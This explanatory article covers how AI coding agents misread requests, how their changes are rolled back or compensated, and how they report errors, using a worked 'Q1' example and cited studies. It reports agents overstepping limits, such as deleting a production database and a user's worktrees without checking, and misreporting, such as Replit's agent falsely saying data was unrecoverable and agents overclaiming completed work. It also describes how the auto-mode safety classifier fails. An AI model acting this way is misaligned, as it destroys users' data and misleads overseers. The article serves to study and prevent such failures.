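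Waghmare and Sufi rated Git commits R1, so the merge case is an exception to their rating. Another procedure might have kept the merge record, so the case doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. The cases with a colleague are more worrying when an agent has misread a request. A long task gives other people time to build on the agent's changes, and a check that only compares the result with the starting state would pass even though the row was lost.

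Waghmare and Sufi ran each of these experiments on a handful of artificial files or tables chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in real work. They also didn't test restoring data while someone else was editing it, which is when some of the worst collisions happen.

The ratings are weaker still. AI helped draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor, who approved most of his own ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Of the 31 tools the registry rated R1, he kept one at that level and moved 30 to riskier levels. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change, so neither set of ratings is clearly right. But mistakes at R1 would do the most damage, because an agent may make R1 changes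 without asking.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The primary account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the company's founder. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

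Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so it hadn't misread a request. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds.

PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS's newest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

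Railway recovered everything, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the data came back two days later. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps offsite copies in case of events such as a data-centre failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab describes what happened to the ordinary backups more mildly than Crane does, saying the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

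The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. Deleting it through the dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo the deletion. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window didn't cover API deletions. Railway has since extended the window to include them.

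PocketOS could not undo the deletion, but Railway could, with difficulty. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, it turned out to be R3, though nobody at PocketOS could have known that on the Friday. An agent shouldn't count on a rescue like this. Railway's offsite copies helped because the agent had deleted a whole volume. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables inside a database asked for the same help and was told that the two situations were very different.

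### Preparing for a mistake

An agent usually can't tell at the start of a task that it has misread the request, so it has to spend time and effort preparing for repairs it may never need.

The Q1 agent can easily take back six of its 18 actions because it works on a branch. The branch has to be merged at the end, which gets harder as other people change the main copy. A test copy of a database takes up storage and goes out of date, and it protects the live system only if the agent's commands go to the copy. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data, instead of only cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon's cloud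 support staff.

Saving the second dashboard table would have taken the Q1 agent one more action. If the copy takes 10 seconds and rebuilding the old contents would take an hour, the copy is worth making when the chance of needing it is above 10/3,600, or about 0.3%. Copying a very large table may take an hour, though, and a copy of customer data has to be protected and eventually deleted. The agent should keep the copy somewhere the command that changes the table can't reach. It should also record what the table looked like after its change, so it can tell whether anyone else has edited the table since.

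Small commits help the agent keep the good parts of its work. If the Q1 agent commits the new layout separately from the sales figures, it can later drop the January-to-March figures and keep the layout. With one large commit, it would have to separate the changes first. Small commits take a few extra commands and clutter the history, and some may capture a half-finished state that doesn't work. They also don't protect the dashboard tables, which aren't in Git.

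Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps. If the Q1 agent had waited until the report was finished to email the leads, it would have read the file header first. But the leads would have received their figures later, and some steps can't wait. For example, a cheap flight may sell out while an agent is still refining the itinerary.

The agent can also state how it interprets the instructions before it acts. Doing so at step 1 would have let the user correct the Q1 agent before there was anything to repair. People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Some of those rejections will be about the method or a change of mind rather than a misinterpretation.

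Like a question, a plan interrupts the user and may delay the work. It can also hide the mistake. An agent that hasn't noticed its assumption might write "I'll compile the Q1 figures", and the user would agree even if the two had different dates in mind. The plan therefore has to replace the user's terms with specific dates, file names and recipients.

### Permission checks

A harness can also ask the user before each risky action. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recordings of ordinary benchmark tasks and found that their default policy, which asks at R2 and above, would have asked 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 originally successful runs would have finished without asking the user.

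People soon stop reading prompts that come this often. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or change files. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote Git branches, which are stored on a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

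Anthropic calls these overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. In both examples, the agent also misread a vague request.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, and in August it announced that the mode would become the default on most subscription plans. It replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check:

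1. Tools that can only read run without a check.
2. So do edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review those through version control.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second model that compares the action with what the user asked for. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.
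4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. An agent that has misread a request therefore can't use its explanations to influence the classifier's decision. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them.

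In June 2026, Anthropic blocked Claude Code from running four Git commands that discard local work, unless the user has asked to discard it. Git can't restore edits that were never saved in it. The same release, also described in Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026), stops the agent from altering a commit that it didn't make in the current session. It also blocks commands that tear down cloud infrastructure unless the user named the specific set of resources. By August, the classifier also had information about which uncommitted changes a destructive Git command would affect.

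In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode's classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, but it let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. Agents are also most likely to misread their users when consent is ambiguous, so the classifier is weakest in the cases where misreadings are most likely.

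In a later study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study also doesn't show how auto mode handles unclear consent.

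Auto mode would probably have allowed all 18 of the Q1 agent's actions, since each one served something the user had asked for. The line about the fiscal year was in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

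## Undoing and repairing the work

Suppose the user answers the Q1 agent's question with "April to June". Before the answer came, the agent finished the layout and the user read the draft. The agent now knows which quarter to use, but it shouldn't delete the January-to-March figures right away. It may be wrong about what its 18 actions did, and other people may have changed the same files and tables in the meantime.

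### Taking an inventory

The agent first lists every change it has made, using the recorded trajectory. Its context is less reliable, because compaction may have removed the early steps and models sometimes alter past events when a plan changes. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) tested several models on a wedding-day schedule in which a driver, Pat, reaches the airport at 12:40 to collect two guests. They then told the models that at 1:00 an accident had tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new schedule in which Pat left for the airport just after 1:00, as though he had never made the first trip.

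Shell commands need the most care. One command can change dozens of files, and the trajectory may contain only the command and an empty result, so the agent has to check the files to see what changed.

The agent then compares its list with the actual state, because a recorded result can mislead. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied actions that succeed but whose confirmation is lost. For example, a payment service charges a customer $1,200, but the connection drops and the agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, the customer pays twice. Two small open models handled 83.5% of test runs when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of those same runs when the confirmation was lost. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials. Newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better when they retried this way.

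Checking the actual state before retrying helped, but how much depended on when the fault struck. These are the recovery rates for the two commercial models on four workflows, counting only the runs that succeeded without a fault:

| When the fault struck | Retry without checking | Check the actual state first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
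| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

The 25.9% came entirely from one workflow, a cloud deployment, where the check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent could move on to the next step. In another workflow, a leftover lock file stopped Git from working, and identifying the problem didn't give the agent a way to fix it. These faults were in the systems around the agent, which interpreted the user's request correctly throughout. But repairing a misreading also takes a series of actions, and any of them can time out. Sah and colleagues list faults during an undo as a separate category but didn't test them.

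The inventory also has to cover changes by other people. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. Git records who made each commit, but not who made uncommitted edits. The agent can recognise someone else's uncommitted edits by comparing the file with what it last wrote there.

Finally, the agent marks each item according to whether it came from the misreading, would be the same on either reading, or belongs to someone else. This is what the Q1 agent finds:

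| Item | Current state | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the three leads | Delivered | Misreading |
| Dashboard table of sales by region, with a saved copy | January-to-March figures, and a note that a colleague typed in an hour ago | Misreading, except the note |
| Dashboard table of sales by product, with no saved copy | January-to-March figures, and an empty notes column | Misreading, except the missing notes |
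| Four file edits containing sales figures | On the branch | Misreading |
| Two file edits to the layout, and the layout work since step 19 | On the branch | Same on either reading |
| A new introduction to the report | The user committed it to the branch | The user's, but it quotes the agent's January-to-March total |

Deleting the notes was a separate mistake. Staff type notes about each region and product into the tables by hand, and the agent's script replaced both tables entirely. It would have deleted the notes even if it had used the April-to-June figures. An agent that checked only for wrong dates would probably miss this.

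### Three ways to repair

In a full rollback, the agent returns everything to a saved state from before the mistake and redoes the work. This is useful after a misreading because it also removes wrong choices the agent hasn't recognised. It makes sense when the mistake came early, the saved state is complete, and nobody else has built on the work.

In a selective reversal, the agent undoes only the affected changes. Git's revert command does this by adding a new commit that cancels an earlier one. Selective reversal works well if the agent committed its changes separately and the inventory is accurate. The agent may overlook something that depended on the wrong reading, such as a chart axis scaled to fit January's sales.

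To correct forward, the agent changes the current state directly into the right one. This is the natural repair when the right result would replace the wrong one anyway, as with the dashboard's sales figures, or when no earlier state exists to return to. The danger is that parts of the mistake remain, because nothing forces the agent to check everything the mistake affected.

An agent can choose between full rollback and selective reversal by comparing how long each would take on average. Full rollback is better when *R* < *S* + *mH*, where *R* is the time needed to redo the good work, *S* is the time needed to sort the good from the bad, *m* is the chance of missing something, and *H* is the time a missed item would waste. If the Q1 layout would take 10 minutes to redo, sorting takes 2 minutes, and there is a 10% chance of missing a figure that would waste 30 minutes, selective reversal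 is better because it takes 5 minutes on average. If the layout took only 3 minutes to redo, full rollback would be better. The comparison applies only if the rollback wouldn't remove anyone else's work.

A case in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently these repairs can turn out. An agent had to fix a software library that reads FITS files, an astronomy image format, and then build a catalogue of images, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It built the catalogue with the wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote the six files with valid images.

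One run tried to fix its mistake without returning to an earlier state. It made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run passed nine of ten checks. Another run restarted from the beginning after each failure, which restored the original files but discarded the finished library repairs. After 26 restarts it had never met all the requirements, and its last attempt passed eight checks. A third run returned to the point just before the catalogue step, kept the library repairs, used the right setting and passed all ten checks.

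The researchers chose this case to illustrate their own system, and the agent had done all the work in the folder. Returning to a midpoint would suit the Q1 task less well, because it would also undo the finished layout and the user's introduction, which came after the wrong figures.

### Rewinding the context and the files together

The third run used AgentRewind, which adds a rewind action to an agent's ordinary tools. It works like this:

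1. Before each of the model's decisions, the system records the context and the state of the workspace folder as one checkpoint.
2. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it calls for a rewind and receives a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt.
4. The system restores the files and the context to that point and adds the note. It takes the earlier messages and tool results from its log, so it doesn't run any of the earlier actions again.

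Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with between five and twelve checks in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learned only which check had failed first. The run ended if the same check failed five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose in all three harnesses, from 62.2% to 87.8%, from 58.5% to 81.7%, and from 67.1% to 82.9%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, where the rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from the beginning on that test did worse than carrying on, with a success rate of 70.8%.

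The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same point. Agents that continued forwards rescued 8% of the runs, while agents that could rewind rescued 30%.

The system has to restore the context and the files together. When it restored the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. The agent was then working among changes that its context didn't record. The success rate was 65.9% when the system restored the files but not the context, and 51.2% when it left out the note.

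The results depend on the feedback that told agents when something was wrong, and a misread task may produce no such feedback. The system also restores only the workspace folder, so it can't reverse a network request or a change at an outside service. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that such systems keep the recovery record inside the program that wrote it, so a failure in that program could destroy the record too.

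Restoring an old context can cause new mistakes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how a naive restore can repeat an effect that has already happened, or bring back a permission that should have lapsed. If the Q1 agent returned to a point before it emailed the leads, its context would no longer include the email, and it might write to them again. The survey also finds that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover with them.

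Similar systems exist for agents that work through a screen. In an example from *BacktrackAgent* (2025), an agent has to find a route to a nearby restaurant in a phone's map app, but opens the page of saved addresses by mistake. An error detector flags the new page as wrong, and a second component replaces the action with typing "nearby restaurants" into the destination box. Zhuang and colleagues briefly describe WebRollback, which applies rollback to web browsing.

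Both deal mainly with cases where the agent is on the wrong page. Going back a page doesn't withdraw a form that the agent has submitted. The error detector, like the observer in Wink, may also miss a plausible misreading.

### What the checkpoints in coding products cover

Several coding agents now come with a rewind feature, and their makers' documentation is fairly frank about the gaps. Anthropic describes the feature in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *file checkpointing* covers the equivalent in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* and the documentation for Kiro, another coding agent, describe similar features:

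| Product | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The conversation, files changed with its editing tools, or both | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents it starts), most edits from outside the session, linked files |
| Claude Agent SDK | Files changed with its editing tools | Changes made by shell commands |
| CodeBuddy Code | The conversation, files, or both | Changes made by shell commands |
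| Kiro's command-line agent | Files changed during the session | Files outside the working folder, and everything once the session ends |

The limit most likely to surprise users is that the rewind menu in Claude Code can't restore a file the agent deleted through a shell command, although it can restore one the agent edited directly. Rewind features like this one save only files and conversations, so they can't return a database to its earlier state or recall a sent message.

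Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt, so a 40-step job started by one prompt has only one checkpoint, at its beginning. Rewinding the Q1 task would remove the layout along with the wrong figures, but it would not change the dashboard tables or the email.

Claude Code's checkpoints normally don't capture the user's manual edits unless the agent has also edited the same file in the session. Restoring that file may then remove the user's changes along with the agent's. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control such as Git.

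### Compensating for what no checkpoint can restore

The best-known method for effects that have no exact inverse comes from databases. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced sagas in 1987 for jobs that run too long to hold everything else up until they finish. As Chang and Geng explain it, a saga splits the job into small transactions, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the finished steps in reverse order. When the fourth step of a job fails, the sequence is:

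`T1, T2, T3, (T4 fails), C3, C2, C1`

In one example, an agent needs to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If it can't book the Cologne hotel, it cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and pays any cancellation fees. The reverse order matters because later bookings depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the flight first and then crashed, the traveller would still be paying for a hotel they couldn't reach.

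SagaLLM applies this to groups of agents. It stores each action's inputs and results outside the models' contexts, along with a map of which actions depend on which, and uses the map to decide which actions to compensate. After cancelling, the agents replan only the affected part of the trip.

The evidence that this works is thin. Chang and Geng give worked examples from four planning problems but no success rates. The systems only had to produce schedules, so none had to cancel a real booking. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the wedding-day accident correctly, though they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible.

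Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *POLAR* when they adapted SagaLLM's compensation method for simulated customer service in airlines, retail and telecoms. They tested it with six models and report that it raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and area. It lowered the score in all three areas for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, the models that did best on airline and retail tasks without it. Their version may differ from the original in important ways, and the score measures completed tasks, so it may miss harm that compensation prevented.

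STRATUS, a system of agents for fixing faults in cloud services, has the clearest results. According to Kang and colleagues, it treats each attempted fix as a transaction of limited length and saves a checkpoint first. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so it can reverse the latest first. The system keeps or undoes the fix based on a single measure of the fault's severity. According to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks.

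A misread report has no such measure, because a dashboard showing January to March looks as healthy as one showing April to June. A saga is similarly limited because it starts compensating when a step fails. After a misreading, the user or some evidence has to trigger the reversal. People can also see and use each step's effects before the saga compensates for them, as the regional leads may already have done.

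### When the agent may undo without asking

Undoing work changes the user's files again, and the user may not want that. Someone who writes "I meant April to June" is asking for different figures, not for the agent to delete the January-to-March ones, which they may want for comparison or may already have pasted into a presentation.

It seems reasonable for an agent to reverse a change without asking if it made the change itself during this task, nobody has used or altered the result since, and it can restore the change if needed. In the Q1 task, that covers the four file edits with sales figures. The agent can usually meet the last condition easily by saving the current state before undoing anything. If other people have built on the change, or the agent isn't sure who made it, it should ask.

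Tan and colleagues' study shows that agents can handle a user's edits poorly. The researchers had agents repair bugs in 200 existing coding tasks. When an agent reached the relevant code, the system made a small, plausible edit to it that conflicted with the task, and told the agent that the user had made the change. These edits averaged seven changed lines. Success rates fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Small edits that fit the task had almost no effect, so the conflict caused the decline.

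In 63.3% of the runs that went from success to failure, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. In another 13.9% it replaced the code with a version that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it dealt with only part of the conflict. The pattern varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures but wrote a wrong replacement in 37.9%. A message announcing the edit didn't reliably help.

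These results need care when applied to misreadings. Tan and colleagues designed every conflicting edit to be wrong, and tests decided the score, so an agent did well by overriding the user. After a misreading, the user's edit may be the first sign of what they meant. If the Q1 user had changed a heading from "January" to "April" without comment, an agent that did well on this benchmark might have changed it back. An edit that conflicts with the agent's plan is a reason to reread the request and, if the edit still doesn't fit it, to ask the user.

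An agent that knows who made an edit can still misjudge how to treat it. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents took turns on the same code, and some of them could see the history of edits. Those agents overwrote more of each other's work, although the researchers had expected the history to prevent this. Transcripts suggest that they often mistook a predecessor's edits, made for a different task, for a failed attempt at their own.

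### Repairing the Q1 task

The Q1 agent first saves the current state, including the wrong figures. It creates a second branch at the latest commit and copies both dashboard tables. It also checks for uncommitted edits, which the new branch wouldn't preserve, and finds none.

Next it writes to the leads, because they may be using the figures now. The email was also its last change before step 19, so the saga order would put it first too. It sends this:

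> The Q1 figures I emailed earlier cover January to March, but Q1 should have meant the fiscal quarter, April to June. Please don't use the earlier figures as Q1 results. I'll send the April-to-June figures when they're ready.

The user asked the agent to tell the leads about Q1, and that request reasonably covers sending them a correction. If the figures had gone to customers, the agent should have shown the user the correction before sending it. If the mail system times out, the agent checks the sent folder for the correction before trying again.

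Restoring the saved copy of the table of sales by region would erase a note that a colleague has added since. The agent instead calculates the April-to-June sales, corrects the sales columns, restores only the old notes from the copy, and keeps the new note.

The table of sales by product is harder to restore. The agent can calculate the sales figures from the monthly data in the same way, but it has no saved copy of the notes. It searches the trajectory and finds that an early query returned the first 20 of the table's 32 rows, including their notes. It restores those 20 notes and looks for the other 12 in database backups and old dashboard exports. If it can't find them, it leaves the cells blank and lists the 12 products so that staff can fill them in. Plausible invented notes would be worse than blanks, because nobody would know to check them. The remade FITS files had the same fault,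 since they behaved correctly but weren't the originals.

The developer Sebastien Guillemot had to piece together his files in a similar way in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he had asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home folder, and the check correctly identified the folder as dangerous. But the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the folder, which held about 700 GB of data, including a week's work, and Guillemot stopped the process too late.

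Claude understood what Guillemot wanted but made a mistake in carrying it out. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of the data from sources that included Git, Nix (a tool for managing software packages) and session logs. An agent's session logs can stand in for a missing backup, but only for text that passed through the session.

On the branch, the Q1 agent reverts the commits that contain sales figures, starting with the newest so that each revert applies cleanly, and leaves the layout alone. It then adds the April-to-June figures. The user's introduction still quotes the January-to-March total, so the agent points this out, gives the new total, and lets the user decide whether to revise the sentence, because a different total may change what they want to say.

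A hard reset to the commit before the first sales figures would have removed them all much more quickly, with a single Git command, but it would also have removed the layout and the user's introduction. Both could have been recovered, because Git usually keeps removed commits for a while and the agent's second branch points to them. If the user had still been writing the introduction and hadn't committed it, however, the reset would have destroyed it, and the only remaining text might have been whatever part the agent had read.

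## Telling the user what happened

By the time the Q1 agent has repaired the files and tables, it has taken dozens of actions, and the user has probably looked at few of them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's report often becomes the main account of what it changed, for the developer and for any agent that resumes the work later. A mistake in the report can therefore cause more mistakes after the repair.

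The agent already mentioned the draft, the two tables and the email when it asked its question at step 19. But the user may have answered "April to June" from a phone and forgotten the rest. Since then, the agent has also discovered the deleted notes and changed much more.

### What to put in the report

After a misreading, the user needs to know:

- **The reading the agent acted on.** "I misunderstood the request" is too vague. "I took Q1 to mean January to March" might remind the user that they pasted one of the charts into a presentation that morning.
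- **The reading it now thinks is correct, and where that came from.** This gives the user a chance to catch a second misreading, for example if they wanted last year's April to June.
- **What it changed**, including messages it sent and anything other people can see.
- **What it has restored**, and whether the result is the original or a reconstruction.
- **What it can't restore.**
- **What the user has to do**, and by when if a backup is about to expire.
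- **What it still doesn't know**, such as whether anyone used the wrong figures.

The agent's message should start with anything the user has lost or must do, because many people stop reading after a few lines. Two sentences are enough for a small misreading, such as when an agent built infinite scroll on its own branch and has replaced it with numbered pages.

The agent should also claim only what it has checked. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every instruction to the database. The agent had made the edit it described but hadn't tested whether it worked. "I've added the calls but haven't restarted the server" would have been accurate and just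 as short.

### Before or after the repair

An agent should report before it repairs anything if a delay could harm the user. For example, the leads may be about to use the wrong figures, or a way of recovering data may be about to expire. Replit, a service that builds and hosts apps, gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for restoring a live database, according to its *Data recovery* documentation. A customer who learns of a deletion on the eighth day can no longer use that history to restore the data.

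The Q1 agent should therefore have told the user about the deleted notes as soon as it found they were gone, before it searched the backups. A colleague might still have had the old dashboard open in a browser tab and could have copied the notes before the page refreshed.

The agent should also report the mistake before attempting a repair that could do harm. Restoring an old backup may remove newer work, and writing new files to a disk can overwrite deleted ones that recovery software might have found. The user may also know of a better copy.

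An agent that reports a mistake early may not yet know the extent of the damage, and it may alarm the user about something it could have fixed in a minute. To limit both problems, it can send a short warning immediately and a full report later. The warning only has to cover what has gone wrong so far, what the agent has stopped doing, and anything the user should avoid doing.

An agent can report a mistake afterwards when the repair is trivial and certain. For example, an agent might rename the wrong one of two configuration files on its own branch, notice at the next step, change it back, and confirm with Git that nothing differs. Interrupting the user would achieve nothing, but the agent should still mention the mistake in its final message, because the same wrong assumption may have affected something it overlooked. Since observers like Wink send reminders the user can't see, the agent's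 report may be the user's only chance to learn about a correction.

### Four real reports

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes a misreading at Mergify, a software company. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a Git repository, which lets a developer have several branches open at once. Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove an outdated one. It did, then pointed out that he had about 30 others and offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore". He replied "Yeah go ahead", expecting it to work out which ones were stale and perhaps show him a list. Instead, it deleted all 29, using a setting that makes Git delete worktrees even if they contain uncommitted changes.

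Gaubert writes that the agent took his words literally and that he was the one who hadn't meant them. This is generous to the agent, because its offer covered only the worktrees he no longer needed, and it never checked which those were.

The agent then told him, "The branches still exist. Only the working directories were deleted." This was true, but the branches held only committed work, and his uncommitted work had been in the deleted folders. The agent didn't mention that loss, and a user who knew less about Git might have concluded that nothing was lost. The agent should have told him that it had taken "go ahead" to cover every worktree, that it hadn't checked for uncommitted changes, and that Git couldn't recover them. It could also have offered to search its session logs, which might have held some of the text, as they did for Guillemot.

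The next two cases involve mistakes in carrying out instructions, not in understanding them, so they are useful here only for how the agent reported the damage. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent was clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The cleanup followed them into the live project and deleted 48,218 files there.

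Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that the agent told the developer when it detected what it had done. Its message began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something" and, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, went on to detail the damage. Telling him to stop was useful because further work on that disk could have overwritten files that were still recoverable. The details mattered too, because the cleanup had also damaged Git's stored data. Git could still list thousands of file names, so a quick look might have suggested the contents were safe. These accounts are all based on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted.

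In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message he found after lunch, in which Claude wrote that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident, and they are not restored". It had also found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but hadn't edited the notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude then asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try again through the browser.

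Baude learned in a few lines which files had been deleted, that they were still missing, how far the original task had got, and what he could do next. He recovered everything through Dropbox. The message didn't explain how the deletion had happened, which he would need to know before giving Claude access to the folder again. But it was right to leave the explanation for later, because he could act on the Dropbox suggestion without it.

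In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database from a project by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, violating his instruction not to make changes without permission. The agent admitted to him, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025).

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so the agent could have checked before answering. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

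Nobody knows whether the agent invented its answer or didn't know about the feature. Either way, a user who is wrongly told that data is safe may skip a repair, and one who is wrongly told it's gone may give up on recovering it or spend days rebuilding it by hand. An agent that hasn't looked up the recovery options should say it doesn't know whether the data can be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account.

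### How often agents admit what they haven't done

In these four cases the damage was too large to hide for long. Everyday misreporting is more often a false claim of success. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, and their share grew over time. In one such episode, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a feature was finished and working. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because a database column was missing.

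Yang and colleagues examined the cases in Tang and colleagues' records in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. The others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

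These cases can't show how often agents admit mistakes, because Yang and colleagues chose only cases in which the agent admitted one. To estimate how common false claims are, they drew a separate random sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat and compared each with the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), including some that were mostly accurate. A claim counted as unsupported if it went beyond what the record established, even if it later turned out to be true.

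Software can do part of the work of checking reports against the record. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks a report into claims and looks for evidence for each. It scored 93.06% on a measure that balances misses against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when asked only to find unfaithful claims. A harness could run a check like this before showing the user a report, although the researchers tested the detector on the same kind of sessions they had studied to design it.

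*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured admissions directly. The researchers gave twelve models five jobs that required reading every file in a folder, such as a security audit or a review of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report the scope of their review. All the files fitted within each model's context. The test was lenient because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

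Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). These are some of the results, as shares of each model's incomplete reviews:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
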